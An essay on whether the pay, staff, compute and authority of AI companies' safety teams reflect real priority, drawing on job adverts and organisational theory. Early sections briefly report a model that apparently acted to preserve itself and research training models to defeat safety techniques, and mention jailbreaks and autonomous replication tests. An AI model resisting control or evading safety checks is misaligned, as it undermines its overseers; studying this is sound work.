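# Pay, staffing, computing power and influence of safety teams inside AI companies

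## Safety teams, their work and the resources they compete for

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models, release them to the public and sell access to them. They also employ safety teams, whose main job is to use research, testing, safeguards or policy to find, measure or reduce the harm those models could do. These harms range from spam and fraud to help with building weapons and, possibly, a future model acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reverse. Other staff do capabilities work, whose main aim is to make models more able or products more useful. Both groups share the same payroll and processors, and depend on the same executives for promotion.

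AI companies say that safety is a priority. Do the pay, staff, computing power and promotions that their safety teams receive support that claim? Whether those resources give the teams any influence over company decisions is a separate question, because a company can fund a team generously and still ignore it.

### What safety staff do

Alignment research aims to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of it is experimental. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a sample project in which researchers train a language model to defeat the company's own safety techniques, then measure how well it succeeds. A technique that fails this test would be a poor defence against a model that became hostile by accident. Other alignment researchers investigate odd behaviour after it occurs. Shah and Farquhar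 (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's team investigated a model that had apparently acted to preserve itself, and traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

Dangerous-capability testing measures what a model could do in the worst case. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton says the team first works out how a model could cause catastrophic harm and which abilities it would need, then designs tests for those abilities, runs them at scale, and predicts when the missing abilities might appear. The engineers build automated systems that can run thousands of variants of a test. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, biological and chemical research, and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

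Safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a capable model. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer, staff found in testing that spammers could use it to write and send more spam. They built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The same team runs classifiers, which are models that scan ongoing conversations for particular kinds of violation.

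Trust and safety, a term AI companies inherited from social media, covers the daily enforcement of the rules against real users. An investigator picks up signs of suspicious activity, reviews what the user was doing, identifies the person or group behind it where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts, roughly as described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Some jobs are very specialised. In July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting enforcement analysts for radiological and nuclear harms and others for financial scams, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

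Policy staff either write the rules for using the model or deal with governments. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic's rule-writers and an outside institute tested when Claude might give voters outdated information, and the company then added a banner that sent users to an authoritative source. Anthropic's Public Policy team, which deals with governments, has a remit that includes model safety and transparency, but also electricity bills, infrastructure investment and export controls. Counting that whole team as safety staff would include people whose work has little to do with harm from models.

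### Where the teams sit

AI companies typically place alignment research and capability testing inside or beside the research division, enforcement closer to the product, and government policy in its own department. These arrangements differ a good deal between companies and change often.

Anthropic's Safeguards organisation combines rule-writing, enforcement, engineering and threat investigation. In 2025 the company set up a separate research team, which works alongside Safeguards on problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In March 2026 it moved the Frontier Red Team into a new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, together with groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy.

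OpenAI has long kept much of its safety work in a unit called Safety Systems. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that in July 2026 the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of VP of Research and Safety. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

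Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Two of its members, Shah and Farquhar, say a "huge number of teams across Google" now also work on testing for and mitigating severe risks.

### The blurred boundary with capabilities work

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the first model until it produces answers that the second one scores highly. This training teaches the model to refuse some harmful requests, but also to follow instructions, which it must do to be sold as a product. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, an advertisement for a post on the Preparedness team, lists the method as one area of experience "in the field of AI safety", though it could fairly be called product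 development too.

Some teams aim to improve both safety and capability. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a group whose goal is to build "safer, more capable base models". Its researchers work on the data, architecture and training methods that also determine how capable a model becomes. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the practical kind of alignment research he favours "looks very, very, very similar to capabilities research". His team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main model, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. It now has a group that works closely with the Gemini teams to get alignment changes into the released model.

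The overlap between safety work and other work makes safety staff hard to count. A company that wants its safety effort to look large can classify instruction-following as safety, while a sceptic can classify the same work as product development. Counts can also leave out people who contribute to safety. A security engineer at Google who builds monitoring for AI agents, for example, may not appear in any safety team's headcount. Sorting people by their main job is workable, but usually only the company knows enough to decide what each person's main job is.

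### Pay, staff, compute and promotion

Total compensation consists of salary, bonus and the yearly value of equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to acquire them. Job advertisements generally give an amount only for salary. The pay line for the OpenAI post above reads "$295K – $445K + Offers Equity", with no amount for the equity. Anthropic likewise publishes a base salary range and says the full package includes equity and benefits and "may include incentive compensation" (a bonus).

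The pay that published salary ranges leave out can exceed the salary itself, and it depends heavily on when a person joined. Suppose two engineers each earn a salary of $350,000 with no bonus, and each receives $800,000 in shares on joining, released in equal parts over four years. The first joins early, and the share price then quadruples. Each year's shares, originally worth $200,000, are now worth $800,000, bringing total compensation to $1.15 million a year. The second joins after the rise, so the same $800,000 buys a quarter as many shares, and total compensation is $550,000 a year. Their published salary range would be the same. Pay parity between safety and capabilities staff therefore means equal total compensation for people of the same skill, level and hiring date at the same company, since a gap between the two groups' averages could come from hiring dates alone.

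A safety team's share of headcount means little without the total it is measured against. Chen put OpenAI's research organisation at about 500 people in late 2025, inside a company of thousands. A hypothetical safety team of 50 would be 10% of that organisation but 1% of a workforce of 5,000.

Compute is the processor time a company has for training, running and studying models. Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, and safety researchers compete with other researchers for this larger part. Safeguards such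 as classifiers draw on a different pool of compute, since they run while customers use the product, over trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anyone calculating safety's share of compute therefore has to decide whether to include them.

Companies ration compute in several ways. At OpenAI, Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months, and staff learn the company's priorities from how compute is allocated. Chen described this in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), where he also mentioned the "backroom deals" by which people try to get processors outside the ranking. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that OpenAI reserves a large block of compute for the methods it expects to scale best,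 even when many smaller projects could use it. Allocations also expire, and OpenAI, which in 2023 had promised one safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, was reassessing its regular compute budget every quarter in 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, once allocated computing power through something like a market. Researchers received credits, the price of processors moved with demand, and colleagues pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep. Google still keeps a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. In a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the former Google researcher Andrew Dai recalled that one such run in 2024 halted some research projects for about a quarter and that some people abandoned their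 work. He added that researchers who want more computing power often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Safety researchers presumably have the same incentive.

Teams outside safety are short of computing power too. Fortune (2026), in an article on shortages even inside the chipmaker Nvidia, quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the allocation of processors "pain and suffering". In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Kim that every OpenAI team has people whose productivity depends directly on their computing power. A safety team that complains of having too little may be no worse off than other teams, and only a comparison can show whether it is.

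Promotion, the fourth resource, affects the other three. A higher level usually brings more pay. In Anthropic's 2024 advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, pay within the advertised range depended partly on a recruit's place on "internal performance ladders". Senior staff also tend to have the right to hire and to attend the meetings where executives divide up compute. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that some researchers at top laboratories work on language models for "the carrot of compute and promo" even when their interests lie elsewhere. If safety work leads to promotion more slowly than model-building, ambitious staff have a reason to leave it regardless of salary.

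### Resources, formal authority and influence

A safety team with few resources can have more influence over launches than a well-funded one. For example, one company might have forty safety researchers who earn as much as the people who build the models and have all the processors they ask for. Before a launch, they report that the new model gives usable advice on making a toxin. The executives launch it on schedule anyway, and the same thing happens with the next two models. At a second company, six people on modest salaries test each model with borrowed processors, but the release procedure requires their signature. When they find a fault, they refuse to sign, and the launch waits three weeks while engineers fix it.

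A safety team can have resources, formal authority or influence. Formal authority is a written right to approve, delay or stop something, while a team has influence if its judgement changes what the company does. A team may have a veto that its members are afraid to use, and a respected scientist with no veto may persuade a chief executive not to launch a product. Spending on a safety team might be a costly signal, meaning an act too expensive for an uncommitted company to copy, or it might accompany decoupling, in which a company keeps a unit to win outside approval and runs its business separately.

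Companies' own descriptions often blur the difference between informing a decision and making it. In Anthropic's advertisement for capability testers, the duties include reports that "inform model release decisions", while the pitch to applicants says "Your code determines whether models with unprecedented capabilities get released". A person who informs a decision can be overruled. The argument over OpenAI's reorganisation is similarly about how much influence safety staff have, and neither side's case depends on the team's pay or size. Chen argued that putting safety under a research executive would let safety staff shape models and launches earlier. Critics answered that a team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

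A safety team may struggle to change a model even when executives agree with it. Shah told Wiblin that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, including speed, languages and instruction-following, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly upset others. As a result, he said, the company can do only a few things for safety at a time. By his account, some of what looks like indifference from outside is delay, which makes it even harder to judge a safety team's influence by what a company has left undone.

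### Why outsiders cannot simply look it up

Measuring safety teams' pay, staffing, computing power and influence directly would require payroll records with levels, hiring dates and equity grants, compute logs sorted by purpose, and a record of every objection a team raised and its outcome. The companies hold these records and publish almost none of them. Google told Bloomberg that a "rigorous, ongoing process" governs its compute, but gave no breakdown. Denain and Wu write that companies "rarely disclose how they allocate their compute". When two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported their research compute spending as part of their stock-market listings, the two analysts still had to estimate how much went to final training runs, a far coarser division than one between safety and everything else. Safety teams are also hard to follow from one year to the next when reorganisations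 change their names or managers.

In the full interview transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Shah said he would prefer that outside auditors get enough access to study a company's practices in detail and publish a partly redacted report. He was unsure whether the political climate would allow it.

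## What theory says pay and budgets reveal about priority

Until auditors get that kind of access, outsiders have to infer an AI company's priorities from the spending they can see. The usual argument is that any company can say it cares about safety, but one that pays its safety researchers well and gives them the processors they ask for must mean it. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Money, staff and compute are scarce, so when the safety team gets more, some other team gets less.
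2. A company that did not care about safety would give its safety team noticeably less.
3. Executives divide up resources according to what they want the company to achieve.
4. The resources, once granted, change what the company does.

Compute is plainly scarce, since processors that OpenAI gives to one research project are unavailable to the others. Money is less clearly scarce, because a company that has just raised billions of dollars can give its safety team a raise without leaving less for their colleagues. Giving up the same block of processors is also a bigger sacrifice during a large training run than in a slack month. The other premises are more doubtful than scarcity.

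### Costly signals

To judge whether an uncommitted company would really spend less, economists use the theory of costly signals, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973 with the example of education. An employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree much harder to get.

Suppose a company gains B dollars a year when customers, regulators and recruits believe it is committed to safety. Sending the signal has a net cost of c to a committed company and u to an uncommitted one. The signal separates the two only if

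c < B < u

because the committed company then gains by sending it and the uncommitted company loses. The size of the bill matters less than the difference between c and u.

Fifty safety researchers paid $1 million each cost a company $50 million a year. If a reputation for responsibility brings in $200 million a year through contracts and easier recruitment, even a company with no commitment to safety will spend the $50 million, so outsiders can't tell from the spending whether a company is committed. A committed company has a lower net cost because it values the research for its own sake. But an uncommitted company also recovers some of its money wherever safety work improves the product, as training a model to follow instructions does.

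Real spending can also serve a different purpose from the one it seems to serve. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the example of a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner. The famous name may attract grants and brighter students, but the university gets less teaching for each dollar it spends, so the salary doesn't prove devotion to teaching. An AI company that recruits a celebrated safety researcher may likewise be buying prestige.

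Companies that are not committed to safety find it harder to copy an act that means giving up something they badly want at the time, for example by diverting processors in the middle of a training run or delaying a launch by a month. Salaries are a poor signal of commitment by this standard.

### Staff who accept less, and staff who can demand more

A compensating differential is a pay gap that arises because workers accept less for a job they value, or demand more for one they dislike. For example, a researcher who could earn $1 million a year building models might accept $800,000 to work on safety. The $200,000 gap comes from the researcher's preferences, so even a company devoted to safety could offer the lower salary. It might use the savings to hire more people, since $8 million hires ten such researchers at $800,000 but only eight at $1 million.

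Lower pay for safety staff is weak evidence of neglect, because a company that takes advantage of its employees' convictions and one that is stretching a fixed safety budget would have similar pay scales. Headcount helps tell them apart, because only the second company spends the saving on more safety staff.

Workers' preferences can also raise safety pay. People who worry about AI may ask for more money to work for a company they consider reckless, so the least trusted company could end up with the best-paid safety team. Using pay parity to measure priority doesn't account for these preferences.

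Equal pay is just as ambiguous a sign of priority. Many safety researchers know how to train large models and work out why they misbehave, and rival companies want those skills. These researchers are scarce and have considerable bargaining power in 2026, so an employer has to match rivals' offers to keep them, whatever it thinks of safety research. Safety researchers will also be paid on par with other researchers at a company that puts all its research staff on one pay ladder because that is easier to run.

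Meyer and Rowan noticed that accountants assume a safety department is necessary and value it at what its staff would be paid elsewhere, because nobody can measure what it adds to the company's output. A high salary is therefore good evidence of a high market price, but much weaker evidence of how much the employer values the work. The pay of risk managers in banks is hard to interpret for the same reason.

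Two comparisons would partly separate the priority a company gives safety from the effect of competition for model-builders on pay. First, enforcement analysts and rule-writers cannot easily switch to building models, so if a company pays them well above what other employers offer for similar work, that competition is unlikely to be the reason. Second, if the model-building team asks for a safety researcher who is qualified for both jobs and executives refuse to move that person, they give up some capabilities work for safety, whatever the researcher's salary.

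### An invented example

Under Bayes' rule, the strength of such evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence at a committed company divided by the probability of seeing it at an uncommitted one. An observer multiplies their initial odds that the company is committed by this ratio to get the updated odds.

All the percentages in this example are invented. Suppose an observer starts by assuming a 50% chance that a company is committed to safety. Suppose 90% of committed companies pay safety and capabilities staff equally, but so do 70% of uncommitted ones, because they have to match rivals' offers. Suppose also that 80% of committed companies give their safety team the compute it asks for, while 40% of uncommitted ones do.

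| What the observer sees | Committed companies | Uncommitted companies | Chance of commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Unequal pay | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Compute granted | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Compute refused | 20% | 60% | 25% |

Equal pay has a likelihood ratio of 90/70, or about 1.29, so it barely changes an observer's estimate of whether a company is committed. Granting compute has a ratio of 2, which makes it better evidence. Committed companies grant compute less reliably than they pay equally, but uncommitted companies grant it much less often.

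With these numbers, finding a pay gap changes the observer's estimate more than finding none. If there is a gap, the estimated probability that the company is committed falls to 25%. But that result depends on committed companies rarely having a gap. If 30% of them had one, because their safety staff accept lower pay, both kinds of company would have gaps equally often, and pay would be no evidence either way.

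Equal pay and granted compute together would raise the chance to 72% if the two were independent within each kind of company. They probably are not, since a company with plenty of money can afford both. It would also be hard to replace the invented percentages with real ones, because companies would first have to be sorted into committed and uncommitted by some other method, and which companies are committed is already in dispute.

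### Where departments get their power

The reasoning so far treats a company as if one person decided how to spend its money. In practice, departments compete for resources, and a strong one may get more than executives would have chosen to give it.

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, tried to explain why some departments are stronger than others. They looked at the division of labour instead of at personalities or the chain of command. A department has power, in their theory, when other departments depend on it for something critical, and that depends on a combination of conditions:

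- The department copes with uncertainty, meaning that it deals with unpredictable problems so that others can get on with their work.
- Nobody else can easily replace it.
- It is central. Many other departments' work connects to it, and the organisation would suffer quickly if it stopped.

The idea came partly from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had suggested that people gain power by controlling areas of uncertainty. In the tobacco factories he studied, machine breakdowns were the one event that managers could not plan for. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they had far more power than their rank implied.

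Crozier's maintenance workers, however, fixed the machines. A safety team copes with uncertainty in the same sense if it can establish whether a model is fit for release and correct it if it is not. A team that can only report that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous adds to executives' uncertainty. A safety team is also easy to replace if an outside tester could do its work. Centrality varies a good deal within safety work. If the release procedure requires a team's test results, the company cannot launch a model without that team, whereas researchers studying the risks of future models could stop work for six months without delaying a launch. The theory implies that such researchers will have little power, however many of them the company employs.

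Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that his group tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which were suitable because each had the same simple set of departments. Across 28 departments, no single condition was enough for a high power score, and the most powerful departments met all of them. Later support was more mixed. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version, in which how much the conditions matter depends on how far a department controls something critical.

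Critics had complained that earlier theories of this type neglected how people in organisations use power. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the new version was open to similar objections. This weakness matters for safety teams because somebody has to decide which uncertainties are critical. If executives worry about a late launch and consider misuse of the model unlikely, the people who can get the product out on time will have the power.

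### Power and budgets in universities

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik (1974) examined whether power of this kind affects budgets. They measured each department's share of the general funds for 29 departments at the University of Illinois over 13 years. Administrators had some discretion in dividing these funds. To measure power, they asked department heads to rate every department, including their own, on an eight-point scale. They also used university records to count each department's seats on important committees. The two measures of power agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61.

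Pfeffer and Salancik found that more powerful university departments received larger shares of the budget, even after allowing for workload, national rank and number of faculty. Workload also mattered, but the more powerful the department, the less closely its money and teaching staff followed its workload over time.

In a companion study the same year, the two researchers used the survey to find out where departments' power came from. The heads' ratings of power correlated strongly (0.72) with a department's share of restricted funds, which came largely from outside grants and contracts, but only weakly (0.14) with how much undergraduate teaching it did.

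Salancik and Pfeffer also had the department heads rank seven resources by how scarce and how critical they were. Graduate fellowships came first on both counts. The list included two kinds of computer funding, but neither ranked in the top four. A department's power, as rated by the heads, correlated at 0.58 with its share of graduate fellowships but only 0.15 with its share of summer faculty fellowships, which the heads considered less critical. Salancik and Pfeffer concluded that power matters more when a resource is scarce and everybody needs it. This applies to compute in an AI company, which is both scarce and needed by everyone.

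The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Once the researchers controlled for objective criteria, the correlation between the heads' ratings and graduate fellowships fell from 0.58 to 0.25. When they instead measured power by seats on the university's research board, the correlation was 0.83 after the same controls. But the board handed out some of these resources itself, so the study was partly correlating control over the resources with receipt of them.

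Research at other universities supports the link with scarcity, though the details differ. Hills and Mahoney (1978) studied 30 budget units at the University of Minnesota between 1964 and 1975. In good years, discretionary increases went mainly to units with large existing budgets and heavy workloads. In the lean years from 1971 to 1974, workload no longer predicted who got more, but having an external advisory board did. The board's standardised coefficient, which measures effects on a common scale, rose from 0.14 in the good years to 0.41 in the lean ones. Committee seats did not help units win increases in either period, perhaps because the Minnesota committees did not allocate money. Pfeffer and Moore (1980) compared two University of California campuses and found that power had stronger effects at the one with less to spend.

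The same pressures may affect pay. The working paper *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes* links a department's power to its success in job evaluation, the procedure organisations use to decide what a job is worth. It also proposes that power brings resources, which help to preserve power. If so, the Illinois correlations may arise partly because large budgets make departments powerful.

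A generous budget for an AI company's safety team could therefore mean that the team is strong, whatever the executives think of its mission. That makes the budget weaker evidence of priority but stronger evidence of influence. But a team might owe its budget to outside admirers, as the Minnesota units with advisory boards may have done, and still have no say over launches.

Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, defended this sort of politics as one of the few ways to keep an organisation in touch with its circumstances. They thought formal authority and regulations tended to shield the organisation from those circumstances. On their view, a safety team should gain power as misuse or accidents become the company's most pressing problem. That would work tolerably well for harms that build up slowly, but with a sudden catastrophe the team would gain power too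 late. For that kind of risk, a written veto has the advantage that the team keeps it through the years when the danger seems remote.

### Decoupling

A team may also receive money, staff and compute without affecting what the company does. Meyer and Rowan explained how this can happen. Courts, regulators and investors come to expect every responsible organisation to have a certain kind of department. An organisation without one looks negligent and may face higher insurance premiums or legal liability, so it sets one up whether or not it improves the work. The department's rules then get in the way of production, and managers keep both going by separating them, which is called decoupling.

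Meyer and Rowan included safety departments among their examples. They also mentioned No Smoking signs, which help protect a firm against charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them.

Decoupled organisations tend to have vague goals, avoid inspections and collect little information on results. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". An AI company would be doing the same if it counted its safety tests but kept no record of the launches they changed. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be more common where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Customers cannot tell whether a safety team has reduced the chance of a catastrophe, though they can tell within minutes whether a model writes bad code.

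None of this requires anyone to be lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that most people in such organisations act in good faith, and that committed staff often make things work informally. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms left the response to local units without coordinating it, the separation was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Meyer and Rowan also thought that a department that exists for show can acquire real power, because outside prestige strengthens its position within the organisation.

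Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) divides decoupling into two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as when an AI company promises to test every model before release and then skips the tests. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the work has little connection to its purpose. For example, the company might run every test it promised, with a large staff and plenty of processors, but use tests that do not measure the danger.

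Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential form, as outsiders pressed organisations to show that they follow their own policies. It is also harder to detect by looking at resources, because the salaries, staff and compute are all real and a payroll audit would find nothing wrong. Bromley and Powell expected organisations with this kind of decoupling to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. Repeated reorganisation of a safety team would fit that description, but fast-growing companies often reorganise other teams too.

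### When a product deadline nears

Suppose that three weeks before a launch, the safety team asks for two more weeks and more processors to finish testing. In terms of costly signals, a company's behaviour is most informative at this point. Granting the request would now cost an uncommitted company a great deal, so it should refuse, while a committed company should agree at least some of the time. Both kinds of company set salaries months earlier and will not change them now. If outsiders will never hear about the request, an uncommitted company has even more reason to refuse, because agreeing would not improve its reputation.

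The theory of compensating differentials predicts that some people who took lower pay for the chance to reduce harm will leave or ask for more money when executives overrule them, because they lose part of what they were working for. Skill scarcity suggests that executives will keep paying safety researchers well but temporarily assign them to help finish the product, because few other people can do that work.

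In strategic contingencies theory, a safety team's power before a launch depends on whether the launch needs the team. If the release procedure requires the team's test results and nobody else can produce them, the team should gain power as the deadline approaches. Researchers working on longer-term problems should lose power. The university studies also suggest that as compute becomes scarcer before the launch, a growing share of it will go to teams that are already powerful.

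Policy–practice decoupling occurs when rules stay in force but people stop following them. *Lost in Translation*, by Voxted, Kappel and Hasle, describes a clear case, based on 88 interviews about workplace safety at four large companies in Greenland. All four chief executives called safety a high priority, but the companies had numerical targets for production and none for safety. One manager under pressure to raise output said that the safety group's four annual meetings "were never held because we never had time for it".

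Means–ends decoupling would be harder to notice. The safety team would get its processors, complete every planned test and deliver its report on time, but the company would launch on the original date whatever the report said.

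## What job advertisements, salary bands and filings show about pay

Pay leaves more evidence outside a company than staffing, computing power or influence does. Job advertisements carry salary ranges, staff share figures with journalists and pay websites, and companies that sell shares to the public have to file accounts. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI usually advertised the same base salary for safety research as for capabilities research. It is much less clear whether total compensation was also equal, because researchers at these companies can earn more in shares than in salary.

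### Research salaries at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI advertised two San Francisco jobs on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Both had a base pay range of $295,000 to $445,000, and they differed mainly in purpose. The *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* would join the team building these systems. The *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* would join the Preparedness team and design safeguards in case people lose control of them.

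Other vacancies allow the same comparison at other dates. The safety vacancies are the pretraining and frontier-risk posts and OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026). The capabilities vacancies are OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026), for work on models that carry out tasks by themselves; *Researcher, Synthetic RL*, for training models in artificial environments; and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, for the team behind the o1 and o3 reasoning models.

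| Date | Safety post | Capabilities post | Base range for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By late 2025 | Pretraining Safety | Synthetic RL | $310,000–$460,000 |
| March–April 2026 | Loss of Control | Agent Post-Training | $295,000–$445,000 |
| June 2026 | Pretraining Safety | RL/Reasoning | $295,000–$445,000 |
| August 2026 | Frontier Risk Mitigations | RSI | $295,000–$445,000 |

The ranges match to the dollar in every row, and they seem to have moved together. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the range for the pretraining safety job fell by $15,000 at both ends. The capabilities ranges in the table fell by the same amount, but that comparison is between different jobs. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI uses one pay scale for most of its researchers, which would make the match weak evidence of how highly it values safety.

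Pay can also differ widely between safety and model-building researchers hired under the same advertised range. A researcher at the top of OpenAI's $295,000–$445,000 range earns 51% more than one at the bottom, and OpenAI says that the offer may depend on location, knowledge, skills and experience. Some safety researchers may accept lower pay within the range because they value the work, which would be a compensating differential. The advertisements don't show whether managers regularly put safety recruits near the bottom of the range and model-builders near the top.

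Some of the capabilities jobs also involve safety. The RL/Reasoning job is meant to advance both "alignment and capabilities", and OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* describes a team that works to make models "safe, efficient, and reliable". Moving the RL/Reasoning job to the other column would make no difference because both columns have the same salaries. Classification matters more for jobs with unusual salary ranges.

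All of these advertisements come from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their own pay, so a match at OpenAI is not evidence of a match at either company.

### Posts with higher or lower ranges

By October 2026 OpenAI had raised the range for the self-improvement safety job to $380,000–$500,000, which moved the midpoint from $370,000 to $440,000. Compared with the August range for the capabilities team working on self-improvement, the new midpoint looks like a 19% premium for safety. But the advertisements are two months apart, and OpenAI may have raised capabilities salaries in the meantime.

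The safety job may also have become more senior. A job board labelled the June version "mid level", whereas the October advertisement mentions managing other staff because the company "might need to rapidly scale" the work. The October advertisement covers London as well as San Francisco. The higher salary could be due to greater responsibility, trouble finding recruits or a decision to give the subject more priority, but outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

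Two capabilities jobs had higher maximum salaries than the safety jobs in the table. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* job on the ChatGPT Agent team had a range of $295,000 to $530,000. In May 2026, OpenAI was offering $445,000 to $555,000 for research on embeddings and retrieval, which help a model find relevant information in a large collection. That range started at the top of the usual range for safety research.

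These two posts are the best evidence in the advertisements that capabilities work pays more than safety work, but they may simply be more senior. Seniority alone can produce such a gap. OpenAI's *Research Scientist, PhD* (2026), a February post in the research department, had a range of $250,000 to $380,000. The Loss of Control post appeared about two weeks later with a midpoint 17% higher, more likely because OpenAI wanted someone with more experience than because it pays safety researchers more.

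OpenAI's best-known safety post is even harder to match with a capabilities post. In December 2025 the company was seeking a Head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, Fortune (2025) reported. A copy of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* lists $555,000 as both the bottom and the top of the salary range. That is $110,000 above the top of the usual range for safety researchers. It is also the top of the range for retrieval research five months later, so the head of a team assessing catastrophic risks might have had the same base salary as a well-paid search specialist. Equity could have made their total compensation very different.

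### Safety jobs outside research

Safety staff outside research have less bargaining power because few of them could switch to building models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026), a post in Safety Systems, had a pay range of $293,000 to $405,000. The top of that range was $40,000 below the usual maximum for researchers in the same department, despite the word "lead" in the job title.

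The pay difference is probably larger for enforcement analysts. Their alternatives are mostly jobs at social media companies, payment firms and banks, so an AI company can recruit them without matching a research salary. That makes the gap a poor measure of how much the company cares about misuse. A better test would compare their pay with that of staff doing similar work elsewhere in the company, such as payment fraud investigators.

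Averaging the salaries of researchers and analysts together can make a pay gap appear where none exists. In an invented example, a safety organisation has 30 researchers on $370,000 and 20 analysts on $200,000, for an average of $302,000. A capabilities team made up entirely of researchers on $370,000 would seem to pay 23% more, although researchers earn the same in both. Companies and their critics could therefore get the result they want, parity or a gap, by choosing whether to count the analysts.

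### What the advertised salary leaves out

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its earlier filings give some idea of how much employees are paid beyond salary. Employee compensation cost the company $1.7 billion in the third quarter of that year, or $106,920 per worker per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is about $1.28 million a year, more than three times the midpoint of OpenAI's usual pay range for research jobs. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies and Anthropic's average includes every kind of job.

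This accounting cost does not include what staff gain when the share price rises. Anthropic's employees held options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which become shares once the holder meets certain conditions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculated that these awards covered shares worth about $232.5 billion at the sale price of $83, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. But employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to use their options, and they had not yet worked long enough to receive the restricted stock units.

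Few employees are likely to have held close to the average of $44 million. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. By the first estimate, at most a little over half the workforce had more than $10 million, and a fairly small group of early employees pulled up the average.

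This spread comes mainly from when people joined. The average exercise price of employees' options was $2.91 a share. Someone with options on 100,000 shares at that price would have paid $291,000 for stock worth $8.3 million on the day of the sale. A new recruit who received $291,000 of stock at $83 a share would have about 3,500 shares. Safety staff would therefore be much richer than product engineers at a company that hired most of its safety researchers early and most of its product engineers later. The opposite would be true at a company that built up its safety team late.

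One-off payments can also create gaps in total compensation between people with equal salaries, and advertised ranges would not show them. OpenAI made special awards to some of its staff in August 2025. Such an award would create a gap if it went to model-builders but not to safety researchers at the same level.

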